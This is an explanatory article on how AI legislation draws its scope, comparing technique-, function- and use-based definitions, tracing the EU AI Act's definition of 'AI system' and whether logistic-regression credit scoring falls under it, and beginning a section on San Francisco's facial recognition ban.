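# Technology-based and use-based definitions in AI legislation, and how exemptions narrow them

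## What a scope clause does and the ways to draw one

The scope clause of an artificial intelligence (AI) law determines which systems, people and activities are subject to the law's requirements, bans and penalties. Legislators draw it in two main ways. A technology-based definition classifies systems by what they are or how they were built, using criteria such as their technique, their technical function, or the amount of computation used to train them. A use-based definition classifies systems by their purpose or their role in a decision, whatever software they contain. Several American cities used a technology-based definition when they banned their own departments from using facial recognition, while the European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines the two approaches.

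The difficulty is older than AI. The US Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 stops a "video tape service provider" from disclosing what its customers watch, and defines the provider as a business dealing in "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual material". Users of Hulu, an internet streaming service that rented out no tapes, later sued the company under the Act over its handling of their viewing records. A federal court in California read the Act as a law about video content, whatever the means of delivery, and concluded that Congress had added the words about similar material so that the protection would outlast the cassette (Birnhack, 2012). Without those words, the Act would not have covered disclosures by a streaming service.

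### The parts of a scope clause

The 1988 Act has most of the parts that a scope clause can have. The definition is the phrase about cassettes and similar material. The covered actor is the provider, so a neighbour who gossips about someone's rentals does not violate the Act. The covered act is knowing disclosure, so the Act does not apply to a shop that only studies its own records. Some disclosures are exempt, including those the customer has agreed to in writing and those the police obtain with a warrant. The Act has no threshold, a number below which it does not apply, so a shop with forty tapes had the same duty as a national chain. Later AI laws rely heavily on thresholds. California's 2025 act on frontier models, the largest general AI models, sets one for the computation used to train a model and another for the developer's annual revenue.

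Lawyers also sort these parts by subject. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates material scope (what a law regulates) from personal scope (whom), territorial scope (where) and temporal scope (when). It also distinguishes the term used in the scope clause from the definition of that term elsewhere in the law. Schuett later revised the paper to cover the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which applied to providers who put AI systems on the Union's market, to users inside the Union, and to providers and users abroad if the system's output was for use in the Union. A drafter could have narrowed or widened that law considerably by changing the list of providers and users, without changing the definition of "AI system".

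The definition itself can turn on any of six features, and legislators have tried them all.

| The definition turns on | Law | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | US National Defense Authorization Act for 2019, section 238(g) | "A set of techniques, including machine learning … designed to approximate a cognitive task" |
| Technical function | San Francisco's surveillance technology ordinance (2019) | "an automated or semi-automated process that assists in identifying or verifying an individual" by the face |
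| Purpose | EU AI Act (2024), Annex III | systems "intended to be used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons" |
| Role in a decision | EU General Data Protection Regulation (2016), Article 22 | "a decision based solely on automated processing" |
| Training compute | California's frontier model act (2025) | "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" |
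| Developer | The same California act | "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" |

San Francisco's wording covers software that matches a face to a name, whether the police are looking for a murderer or a lost child. The EU's wording on credit covers any AI system meant for judging borrowers, however its makers built it. California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP counts single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Legislators were worried about dangerous capability and chose this count as a measurable proxy for it. A revenue threshold depends only on the company, so two firms with identical models can fall on different sides of it.

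Schuett's shorter list covers how a system is made, what it is used for and what it can do. He classes facial recognition as a use, which shows how easily a technical function is mistaken for a purpose. The software's function is to identify a face, which people may want for purposes such as finding a suspect or opening a door.

### Why definitions misfit

A drafter cannot expect to write a definition that covers every harmful case and no harmless one. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains why by describing rules as entrenched generalisations. A rule has a justification, for example that only responsible people should drive. Officials cannot easily check responsibility, so the rule sets a minimum age of sixteen instead. That age limit is overinclusive, since it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds, and underinclusive, since it lets reckless adults drive. "Entrenched" means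 that officials apply the rule even where it fits its justification badly. A police officer enforcing a 55-mile-an-hour limit measures a driver's speed and has no authority to decide whether 55 was dangerous on that road. An officer told only to ensure safe driving would have to decide that each time. Schauer adds that the misfit tends to grow with the size of the category, and that unforeseen cases can arise even for a rule that fits perfectly today.

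A compute threshold uses 10^26 operations as a proxy for dangerous capability, just as the driving age uses sixteen as a proxy for responsible driving. In Schauer's view, as Judith Wagner DeCew reports in a review of his book on rules, a mismatch between the proxy and what it stands for does not make a rule defective, but it does raise the question of whether to keep or revise the rule.

Officials may find it easier to narrow a rule than to extend it. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "no dogs" sign. Someone who lets in a well-behaved guide dog seems to claim less authority than someone who stretches the sign to keep out bears and pigs. He warns that this impression depends on whether one fears wrongful enforcement or wrongful inaction more. Where officials share the impression, they will narrow an overbroad AI law more readily than they will extend a narrow one, and the law's coverage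 will shrink until the legislature next acts. The Hulu judge could extend a statute because Congress had invited this in the text.

### A yardstick, and the case against the word "AI"

Schuett treats avoiding these misfits as a legal requirement. Under the EU's principle of proportionality, Union law must go no further than its aims require, so a definition should not be overinclusive. The law should also achieve its aims, so the definition should not be underinclusive. It must also be precise and understandable. The EU's Court of Justice requires that people can know exactly what the law demands of them, and the US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute fails if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Under good legislative practice, a definition should also be practicable, meaning that someone with ordinarily available information can apply it with little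 effort, and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

He then marks four ways of setting scope against the six, and concedes that the marking is subjective.

| Requirement | The term "AI" | Techniques | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not overinclusive | Fails | Fails | Meets | Fails |
| Not underinclusive | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Precise | Fails | Meets | Meets | Meets |
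| Understandable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Practicable | Debatable | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Flexible | Meets | Unknown | Debatable | Meets |

The column for "AI" is the weakest, and Schuett concludes that legislators should not use the term to set a law's scope. Definitions based on achieving goals include game-playing programs that need no regulation, and they can exclude a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because it does not achieve its goals. Definitions that compare AI with human intelligence rely on a concept that has no settled definition. Against the objection that courts deal with vague words all the time, he argues that some words are vaguer than others, that "AI" is among the vaguest, and that leaving the matter to judges only changes who has to solve it.

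The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI, but he regards the term there as an "empty shell". The operative parts were an annex listing techniques and an annex listing high-risk uses. Of the two, the final Act kept only the annex of uses.

He proposes combining elements, as in a law for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (supervised learning means that software learns from labelled examples). This reduces overinclusion. Avoiding underinclusion is the one requirement that no column meets, and combining elements cannot help with it, because each condition joined by "and" can only remove cases. The example law would not cover a police force whose facial recognition software learned in some other way. His favourable rating of definitions based on applications also assumes that somebody knows the application when the law has to apply, and with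 a general chatbot that is often only the user.

Few legislators have taken the advice. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wayne Law Review, 2025), Weitzel examined 100 AI-specific laws, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, all in force or formally adopted. He found them through news reports, tracking services, law firms' client alerts, think tanks and country-by-country searches, then coded each definition by hand, word by word, and grouped the words into themes. Autonomy or decision-making appears in 54 of the 100, learning or adaptation in 46, the production of output in 42, and some imitation of human abilities in 36. Only 17 mention a specific architecture such as statistical modelling.

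According to Weitzel, a quarter of the jurisdictions define AI in wording that would cover a dollar-store calculator, because the required elements are so weak that nearly any program meets them. Many definitions require only "varying levels of autonomy", and he points out that a computer told to show a picture of a dog on an ordinary full screen sets about two million pixels without further instruction. This matters less if a law's duties attach only to a list of risky uses, because no duties would then apply to a calculator even if it counted as AI.

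He also reports that 32 of the hundred documents have no definition. Many of these, such as the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, are not binding and so have no scope to set. The collection is neither complete nor random, so the fractions describe these hundred documents and are only a rough guide to AI law in general.

### The dispute over technology-neutral law

Technology-neutral wording describes a function or kind of conduct rather than naming a particular technology. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), treat neutrality as a matter of degree. A park authority could ban AK-47s, guns, weapons, or any activity that might hurt others, with each version more neutral than the one before. Use-based definitions are usually near the neutral end of this scale, and definitions based on technique or compute are usually near the specific end.

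The main argument for technology-neutral wording is that it lasts. American copyright law restricts copying "by any method now known or later developed", so it needed no amendment for each new copying machine. Birnhack adds that neutral wording encourages innovation, because a statute that accepted only one method of electronic signature would give developers less reason to invent a better one and might lock users into that method. Specific wording is also easier for engineers to design around. When several countries legislate on the same online business, general wording makes it easier to keep their laws compatible.

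Paul Ohm, an American law professor, defended technology-specific laws in a 2010 article on surveillance law. He argued that some technical differences deserve different legal treatment. He also argued that specific statutes restrain the executive, because when a new means of surveillance raises new questions, Congress has to settle them openly and officials cannot settle them privately by reading an old statute broadly. His most original point is that specific rules expire on their own. Crootof and Ard quote him as writing that "they sunset when new technologies are introduced". For example, a law on telephones does not govern the internet. Crootof and Ard think this helps legislators who know little about a new technology, because a rule tied to the technology expires at a less arbitrary time than one with a fixed expiry date.

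The forty-year history of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, the 1986 statute on American police access to communications data, suggests that legal categories do not lapse when technology changes. The Act's categories stayed in force as communication moved online and sorted new messages by distinctions from 1986. Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, points out that the wiretap rules still give electronic communications weaker protection than spoken or telephone conversations, for instance on whether a court must exclude evidence that investigators obtained unlawfully.

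The same history is a problem for advocates of technology neutrality. The drafters meant the statute to accommodate new technology, but parts of it are decades out of date, according to the Brookings commentary *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026). Birnhack calls technology-neutral legislation largely a myth, because drafters write with the machines of their own day in mind even when they name none. Crootof and Ard give the example of rules requiring truck drivers to stop and rest, which seem neutral but do not fit self-driving trucks. Drafting may not be the only problem. *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, a reply to Brad Greenberg's critique of neutral copyright law, accepts much of the critique but attributes part of the trouble to courts that did not keep to the neutral approach.

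Much of the disagreement is about who should decide the cases nobody foresaw. Specific wording leaves them to the legislature, while neutral wording leaves them to regulators and judges, who at least decide once the new technology exists. Ohm's argument about expiry also applies differently to AI rules than to surveillance powers. The government loses a power when a new kind of interception replaces the one a statute authorises, whereas residents lose a protection when a city's ban on one kind of software goes out of date. The argument from ignorance carries over better, since legislators who write about AI often have to guess what the technology will look like in a few years.

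### How coverage shrinks

A definition sets only the outer limit of a law, and systems within that limit can still be excluded in four ways. The simplest is an express exemption. For example, the EU AI Act's entry on creditworthiness leaves out systems that detect financial fraud. A second is official guidance, which needs no legislative vote. In February 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that place some simple statistical software outside the Act's definition of an AI system.

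People regulated by a law can avoid it by changing the system, the supplier or the procedure until it falls outside the definition, while they go on doing the same thing. Birnhack describes how, after American courts applied copyright law to the file-sharing service Napster, developers built successors with designs that were harder to regulate. Weitzel suggests that definitions requiring autonomy could be avoided in the same way. A developer could have the system make a recommendation so confidently that the average user rubber-stamps it, and the decision would then count as human. Avoidance is harder to study than exemptions or guidelines, which leave dated texts, because from outside it can look exactly like compliance.

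Technical change can make legal categories hard to apply without anyone intending it. Before the 1986 communications statute, American courts struggled to fit cordless telephones into the existing categories. Laws can also remain in force after the things they describe have largely disappeared. Crootof and Ard cite a New York statute that requires a seat for the operator of a passenger elevator.

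"Carve-out" here means any exemption or official reading that takes something out of a law. Some carve-outs repair a drafting error, such as a ban on dogs in restaurants that also covers guide dogs. If a definition of AI covers calculators, a guideline that excludes them takes no protection away from the public. The test is whether the excluded system poses the harm the law aims to prevent, and that can be arguable. The exception for fraud detection spares banks a burden on a useful tool, but software that wrongly flags a customer as a fraudster may shut that person out of banking as surely as a low credit score would.

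### Four systems on which the definitions disagree

A bank scores loan applicants by logistic regression, a statistical method much older than today's AI. It multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight estimated from past loans, adds the results into a total z, and converts z into a probability of default, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). This purpose is on the EU's list. Under a definition by technique, whether the system counts as AI depends on whether the definition covers so simple a formula, while under a definition by role it depends on what the loan officer does with the probability.

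A phone that unlocks when its camera recognises the owner's face is verifying an individual by their face. That is the function described in San Francisco's wording, even though the phone does not search a crowd or watch anyone.

The EU treats systems intended for evaluating learning outcomes as high-risk. When a teacher asks a general-purpose chatbot to grade essays, the teacher has chosen that use, and the chatbot's maker may not have intended it.

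A general-purpose model trained on 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would fall under the EU's strictest rules for such models, because the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. California's frontier act would not cover it, however capable it is, because the act's threshold is 10^26.

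## Definition by technique: how the EU decided what counts as AI

The EU's definition of an "AI system" went through four main versions. The European Commission wrote the first in April 2021. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, narrowed it in December 2022, and the European Parliament widened it again in June 2023. Negotiators for the three institutions then agreed on the wording that became Article 3(1) of the AI Act, and in 2025 the Commission added guidelines on how to interpret it. A bank that scores loan applicants by logistic regression is a good test case for all of them. Every version of the Act listed credit scoring as a high-risk use, but several left room for doubt about whether such an old technique counts as AI.

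### The list of techniques in the 2021 proposal

Under the Commission's proposal, an AI system was "software that is developed with one or more of the techniques" named in an annex. The software also had to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people had set. Most useful programs do that, so nearly everything depended on the annex. The European Commission put three entries in it:

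- Machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data. The entry named supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and also deep learning.
- Logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which people write down facts and rules and the software draws conclusions from them. Expert systems, such as early programs for medical diagnosis, belong here.
- "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods."

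Logistic regression is a statistical method, so the annex covered the bank's scorer.

According to its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), the Commission wanted a definition neutral enough to last, and it attached the list to give companies legal certainty. It planned to keep the list current by delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts itself and that Parliament or the Council can veto. This power to edit the list made it less certain what the list would cover in later years. Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a Name*, saw updating by delegated act as an advantage, because amending the Act itself could take years. Boone (2025), in *The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act*, instead wanted a definition that was broad enough for future technology and could be changed only through the legislative process.

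### Whether computing an average is AI

Patrick Glauner, a professor at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, raised the main objection to the list at a joint session of German and French parliamentary committees in May 2021. As Glauner (2022) wrote in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, the proposal would classify even a program that computes the mean of some numbers as AI, because it uses a statistical procedure. Almost all software would then count as AI, and every company that used any would face risks it could not foresee. He also noted that AI built purely in hardware would not be covered, because the definition began with the word "software". The Center for Data Innovation also concluded in *More Than Meets the AI* (2021) that the text covered most software, and asked for a narrower definition that would cost the European economy less.

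Glauner was right that calculating a mean would count as AI, but the consequence he drew is weaker because the heavy duties applied only to listed uses. For the same reason, it matters little whether Weitzel's dollar-store calculator counts as AI. Renda and Engler cite a Commission estimate that fewer than one AI system in ten would be high-risk.

The objection is stronger for the listed uses. Software that averages exam marks uses statistics and helps assess students, so a strict reader could have placed it under the same duties as a neural network that grades essays. Glauner compared those duties to the ones for running nuclear power plants or developing aircraft. He recommended that the EU describe its banned and high-risk uses without mentioning AI, because people might do the same things by other methods.

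### The reward for choosing an excluded method

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the Hertie School in Berlin who advised on the Act, also thinks that technique is the wrong test. *From Definition to Regulation* (Bryson, 2025) describes her call with a German digital-policy official who told her that machine learning is different from regular computer science. She thought this was true but irrelevant. In her view, even if a decision system were built "using clockwork and hamsters", a person it denied a loan should get enough explanation to check that the bank had respected their rights.

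The call made Joanna Bryson angry enough to write an essay for *Wired*, published in March 2022. If a law covers only complex methods, a firm can shed its duties by choosing a simpler one, and the people it judges may get a worse decision with no paperwork behind it. The Hertie School's notice *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition* quotes her warning that the wrong definition might push companies and governments "to use the second-best system. Or third". She adds that a firm with a simple system hardly needs the exemption, since it can easily defend that system in court.

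Renda and Engler describe an easier workaround. Once training ends, a machine learning model is often a fixed procedure, which a developer could write out as ordinary step-by-step code and call a rule-based program. This takes little work for the bank's scorer, which is one line of arithmetic once its weights are estimated. That line doesn't show whether a computer derived the weights from past loans or a manager chose them.

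How many firms would choose a simpler model to avoid the law depends on how compliance costs compare with the savings from a complex one. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a complex model saves a lender five cents in bad debts for every hundred euros lent, compared with a simpler model that the law ignores. Bryson recalls that, in the debate at the time, an American think tank put the cost of the Act at about two million euros per company per year, while her co-author Meeri Haataja, who had run software companies, estimated 80,000 to 200,000 euros. If Haataja's range is also yearly, the complex model's savings would cover compliance once the lender lends €160 million to €400 million a year. At two million euros, it would have to lend €4 billion a year.

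So under a narrow definition, mainly small lenders would be tempted to avoid the Act if Haataja's estimate is right, but most lenders would be if the think tank's is. The Center for Data Innovation asked for a narrow definition even though the significant costs it warned of were a good reason to expect avoidance.

The argument is about incentives, and neither Bryson nor Renda and Engler give an example of a firm that has made such a switch. The effect would be hard to see in credit anyway. Logistic regression is already widely used in underwriting and credit scoring, according to *What Is an AI System, Actually* in the newsletter AI Law Decoded, so a law that exempts it would reward many lenders for keeping the method they already use.

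Glauner and Bryson agree that a harmful use is harmful whatever the method, but the dispute over the definition was partly about whether to have the Act. Glauner concluded that existing law, which regulates by use case, was enough and that the EU hardly needed an AI law. Bryson concluded that the law should define AI in general terms and rely on its list of uses to determine what it regulates.

### The Council narrows and Parliament widens

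The Council agreed its text in December 2022. To distinguish AI more clearly from simpler software, it removed the entry on statistics and covered only systems "using machine learning and/or logic- and knowledge-based approaches". These systems also had to operate with "elements of autonomy" and infer how to achieve their objectives. The final Act kept the inference requirement.

The Helsinki Institute for Information Technology (HIIT) defended this version in *Next steps for the EU's AI Act*, arguing that it would not need constant updating and would cover only the kinds of AI most likely to pose risks. HIIT also saw an advantage for national parliaments, which would clearly keep the power to regulate software outside the EU's definition. In principle, that answers part of Bryson's worry, because national law could still cover a system that EU law doesn't, but a lender could then face as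 many as 27 sets of rules.

Grady (2023) went further in *The AI Act Should Be Technology-Neutral*, asking the legislators to cover only specific approaches that create significant challenges. A month later, Renda and Engler called a broad definition technologically neutral, which shows how loosely the term was used. Grady worried that the law would burden programs without novel risks just because they were called AI, whereas Renda and Engler wanted it to cover programs with familiar risks even if they weren't called AI.

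They pointed to comparable dangers from rule-based systems. Researchers have documented racial and gender bias in computer programs going back to the 1970s, and even a very simple automated process can harm someone whose file contains an error. If nobody explains the decision, a linear regression is as opaque to the person affected as a neural network.

The Council's text left it unclear whether the bank's scorer counted as AI. Estimating weights from labelled examples is supervised learning by the standard textbook definition. But a lender could reply that statisticians were fitting such formulas long before the term existed, and that the governments had deliberately removed the word "statistical".

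Parliament turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. Its 2019 AI principles described AI as a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, with "varying levels of autonomy". This definition names no technique. Bryson reports that the national representatives spent the first eleven of their twelve months arguing about definitions.

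According to Renda and Engler, the European Parliament was leaning in February 2023 towards the OECD definition as adapted by NIST, the American standards institute. They favoured such alignment because foreign governments are more likely to copy EU rules that use a shared vocabulary, though they doubted that this would happen. The amendments Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 define AI as a machine-based system that generates outputs for "explicit or implicit objectives". HIIT complained that this could cover almost any system with a level of autonomy. It certainly covers the bank's scorer, which takes an applicant's details and returns a prediction unaided, and probably also a scorecard whose weights the loan officers set by hand.

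### The final wording

The OECD revised its definition in November 2023 to centre on inference. A month later, the EU's negotiators agreed on the Act and adopted most of the new wording. The Law Society of Ireland, in *Lack of AI definition gives lawmakers difficult task*, traces the final text mainly to the OECD's 2019 wording, but that wording did not include the verb "infers".

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". To meet explicit or implicit objectives, the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to influence physical or virtual environments.

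The techniques moved to recital 12, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide the interpretation of an EU law without imposing duties. There the legislators say that inference includes the ability to "derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", and they name machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that make it possible. These are the same two families the Council listed, and the Council's version also left out statistics. The recital also excludes "simpler traditional software systems" and systems that run only on rules written by people.

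Critics still found the definition too broad. Like Weitzel, *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I* (Truth on the Market, 2024) treated "varying levels of autonomy" as a weak condition. It added that inferring content from input might describe nearly all software, although the recital helps narrow this. Ebers (2024), in a paper on how far the Act is truly risk-based, listed the overly broad definition among the problems to fix during implementation.

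Under the recital, whether a credit-scoring system that adds up weighted facts about an applicant counts as AI depends entirely on how it was made. If a computer estimated the weights from past loans, it derived a model from data, and the system is AI on the most natural reading. If loan officers chose the weights, the system falls outside the definition because people alone wrote its rules. The two systems can use identical arithmetic and produce the same rejection letter, so an applicant could not tell them apart.

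### What the Commission's guidelines include

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on the definition. The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition took effect, and formally adopted the text on 29 July. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split Article 3(1) into seven elements, six of which exclude very little.

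"Machine-based" covers both hardware and software, which closes the gap that Glauner found, and it extends to quantum computers and biological systems that can compute. The autonomy requirement excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program whose user types in every input still qualifies if it works out the output itself. Adaptiveness is optional, because under the Act a system "may" have it. Objectives can be implicit in the training data, and the Commission distinguishes them from the intended purpose, which the high-risk list is based on. An office assistant's objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks. The remaining two elements, output and influence on an environment, are just as easy to satisfy, since changing data in another program is enough.

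The Commission calls the remaining element, inference, indispensable. It reads "infers … how to generate outputs" as referring to the period when developers build the system, so a model that learned once and never changes again still counts. On that reading, developers could not change a system's status by rewriting the trained model as step-by-step code, although an inspector would need records of the development to prove how the system was built.

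The Commission's list of techniques is long. It covers four kinds of learning from data:

- supervised learning, as in spam filters and fraud detection trained on labelled transactions;
- unsupervised learning, as in programs that group chemical compounds to find new drugs;
- self-supervised learning, as in language models that predict the next piece of a sentence;
- reinforcement learning, as in a robot arm that learns to grasp by trial and error.

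Deep learning is on the list too, and so are logic- and knowledge-based methods, with expert systems for medical diagnosis as a leading example.

### What the guidelines leave out

The Commission's reasoning changes when it turns to what the definition excludes. It writes that some systems can "infer in a narrow manner" and may still fall outside, because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. A system can therefore meet the indispensable condition, inference, and still be excluded, partly because it lacks something close to the adaptiveness that the Commission had just treated as optional. The Commission describes four groups of systems outside the definition.

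Basic data processing follows fixed instructions, without any "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of the system's life. Examples are a database search for everyone who bought a product last month, an ordinary spreadsheet, software that calculates a population average from a survey, and a dashboard that charts sales without recommending anything.

Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding good answers quickly. The Commission's example is a chess program that scores positions with a hand-written formula and uses minimax, a method of looking ahead that assumes the opponent will reply as well as possible.

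Simple prediction systems include programs that always forecast the historical average price, or that use last week's mean temperature as tomorrow's forecast. Glauner's example of the mean therefore falls outside the definition on two grounds. The general rule for this group is much wider than these examples, because it excludes every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Taken literally, this would exclude a large neural network on any task where a crude method does equally well, and a company would have to run the crude method to find out.

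The last group consists of systems for improving mathematical optimisation, such as a model that approximates cloud physics to speed up a weather forecast, or one that helps allocate a satellite's bandwidth. The Commission mentions regression in connection with this group.

The categories are not clear-cut. Minimax is a search method, and the Commission lists search methods among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that count as AI. The guidelines count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI in one paragraph but refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" in another. *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), a law-firm commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, claims that the Commission excludes rule-based expert systems altogether. This is an overstatement, since the guidelines list expert systems among the included techniques, but the confusion is understandable.

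### Whether logistic regression is AI

In paragraph 42, which concerns the bank, the Commission excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation from the definition, along with systems that speed up or "approximate traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It reasons that these models can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'", and that many years of established use may be a sign of this.

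The sentence can be read in two ways. If regression is an example of an excluded system, the bank's scorer is not AI. If regression is an example of the older methods that excluded systems speed up, a tool that approximates a regression is excluded, but the sentence does not exclude the regression itself. Technology's Legal Edge and AI Law Decoded both adopt the first reading, which fits the remark about long use, because banks have scored loans this way for decades. The surrounding text favours the second. The heading is about optimisation, both examples concern faster or more efficient computation, and the Commission adds that the adjustments in such systems improve computational performance without altering their decision-making models. The bank's scorer is itself the decision-making model and does not speed anything up.

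If the Commission did mean to exclude regression, its stated reason is hard to defend, because it defines basic data processing as involving no learning or modelling at any stage, and estimating a regression's weights from past loans involves both.

The line would also be mathematically arbitrary. A logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a curve, is a neural network with a single neuron. If the bank put two more such neurons between the inputs and the output, it would have a small neural network, which is on the list of AI techniques. Technology's Legal Edge criticizes the line for putting nearly identical computations on different sides. AI Law Decoded notes that the exclusion also leaves out close relatives of plain regression, such as ridge regression and the lasso, which limit the size of the weights.

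The age of a method is also poor evidence of its safety, as the biased programs of the 1970s show. Bryson heard a Google employee argue on a panel that only machine learning algorithms less than a year old were high-risk. She replied that people had been "liking" pictures of kittens online for at least four years before Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook data, made the practice dangerous.

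The table follows two scorers through every version: the bank's logistic regression, and a scorecard whose weights the loan officers set themselves.

| Version | Deciding words | Weights estimated from past loans | Weights set by loan officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | "Statistical approaches" | AI | AI only if it counts as an expert system |
| Council, December 2022 | "machine learning and/or logic- and knowledge-based approaches" | AI if regression counts as machine learning | Probably not AI |
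| Parliament, June 2023 | "varying levels of autonomy" | AI | Probably AI |
| Article 3(1) with recital 12 (2024) | "infers … how to generate outputs" | AI on the most natural reading | Not AI |
| Commission guidelines, 2025 | "such as linear or logistic regression methods" | Not AI if the exclusion reaches regression itself; AI if it reaches only tools for optimisation | Not AI |

### How guidance that binds nobody can shrink the law

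The Commission says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It also warns against applying the definition mechanically. In practice, the guidelines can still take a whole class of systems out of the Act, because companies have to apply the definition first. If a bank's compliance staff decide that the scorer is not an AI system, nobody at the bank needs to check the list of high-risk uses or write the technical documentation. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) notes that a tool outside the definition escapes much of the Act, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the high-risk rules and up to 7% for banned practices.

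Regulators and courts are unlikely to correct the bank's answer. A national inspector with limited staff has little reason to pursue a lender for following the Commission's published view, which the Commission adopted after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented. The Court of Justice can rule only when a case reaches it. The most likely claimant is a rejected applicant, who would first have to find out what formula the bank used, and the exclusion removes the documentation that would have helped.

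A bank that relies on paragraph 42 takes some risk. When the Court interprets an EU law, its reading normally applies from the day the law took effect, so the bank could learn that it had been in breach all along. An authority would presumably treat the bank's reliance on the Commission as a mitigating factor when setting the fine.

The 2021 proposal had more procedural safeguards. The Commission would have needed a delegated act to remove statistical methods from Annex I, and Parliament or the Council could have vetoed it. Boone's wish was formally met, since only new legislation can now change Article 3(1). But a guideline can have some of the same effect as an amendment, and neither Parliament nor the Council can veto it.

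The law firm Linklaters doubts that much of this matters. Its *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* describes the Act as "inch wide; mile deep", since the main duties apply to a few uses, and the sophisticated technology behind those uses will often clearly be AI. For other uses, the firm calls the question of whether a system counts as AI "largely academic". That is a fair answer to Glauner's worry about ordinary office software, but it works less well for credit scoring, which is on the high-risk list and usually relies on an old formula.

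To handle such cases, Renda and Engler proposed in 2023 that the Act define AI broadly and that a dedicated AI Office work with each sector's regulators to specify which techniques were high-risk in which settings. Regression might then have been covered in lending but not in forecasting a shop's sales. The Commission instead published one set of exclusions for all sectors, so paragraph 42 has the same effect on a sales forecast as on a loan decision.

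The wording has changed little since. The passage on regression is the same in the draft the European Commission approved in February 2025 and the text it adopted in July, although commentators had pointed out the problem in between. The Commission adds in a footnote to that passage that systems already in use before 2 August 2026 benefit "in any case" from a clause protecting existing systems.

The legislature has since amended the Act itself. The amendment appears to have left Article 3(1) unchanged, but it postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament's research service reports in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, last updated on 21 October 2026, that the amended Act will take full effect in 2028. Until the high-risk duties apply, no authority can demand the high-risk paperwork for a credit scorer, and the bank does not yet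 need to know which reading of paragraph 42 is correct.

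## Definition by technical function: city bans on facial recognition

A definition by technical function covers software for the job it does, so a program that matches faces counts whether it runs on a neural network or an older formula. This avoids the kind of question that logistic regression raised for the European Commission. American cities have relied on this sort of definition since San Francisco became the first in the country to bar its own departments from acquiring face recognition, as the City of Berkeley noted in *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019) when it considered a similar ban. By May 2024, 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to prohibit police use, according to a trade association's count reported by MacMillan (2024) in *The Washington Post*.

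Most disputes since then have been about whom a ban binds, which acts it forbids and what police may accept from people it doesn't cover, rather than about what face recognition is.

### San Francisco's wording

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, passed its ordinance by ten votes to one in June 2019, and it took effect on 15 July. *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) defines facial recognition in one sentence, and most of the words affect what the definition covers. The process may be "automated or semi-automated", which covers the usual police system, where software returns a list of similar faces and a person picks one. It only has to assist in identifying someone, so a department can't avoid the definition by calling a match a lead, as police generally do. The definition covers both identifying a person, which means comparing one face with many to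 learn whose it is, and verifying identity, which means comparing the face with a single stored one to check that the person is who they claim to be.

Finally, the process must be based on the individual's face. Software that blurs or counts faces in a video does not identify anybody, so it falls outside the definition. So does software that guesses a stranger's age or mood without naming them.

The ban makes it unlawful for a department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" either the technology or any information obtained from it. "Obtain" covers gifts and free trials as well as purchases, and "access" covers logging in to someone else's system. "Retain" mattered immediately because the police had begun a 90-day test of a face-search system for mugshots in January 2019, while the supervisors were still debating. Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones*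 (2019) reports that the department turned off access when the trial ended but dismantled the servers only once the ban was in force. TechSpot's *San Francisco tweaks facial recognition ban* adds that city officials had not known about the test.

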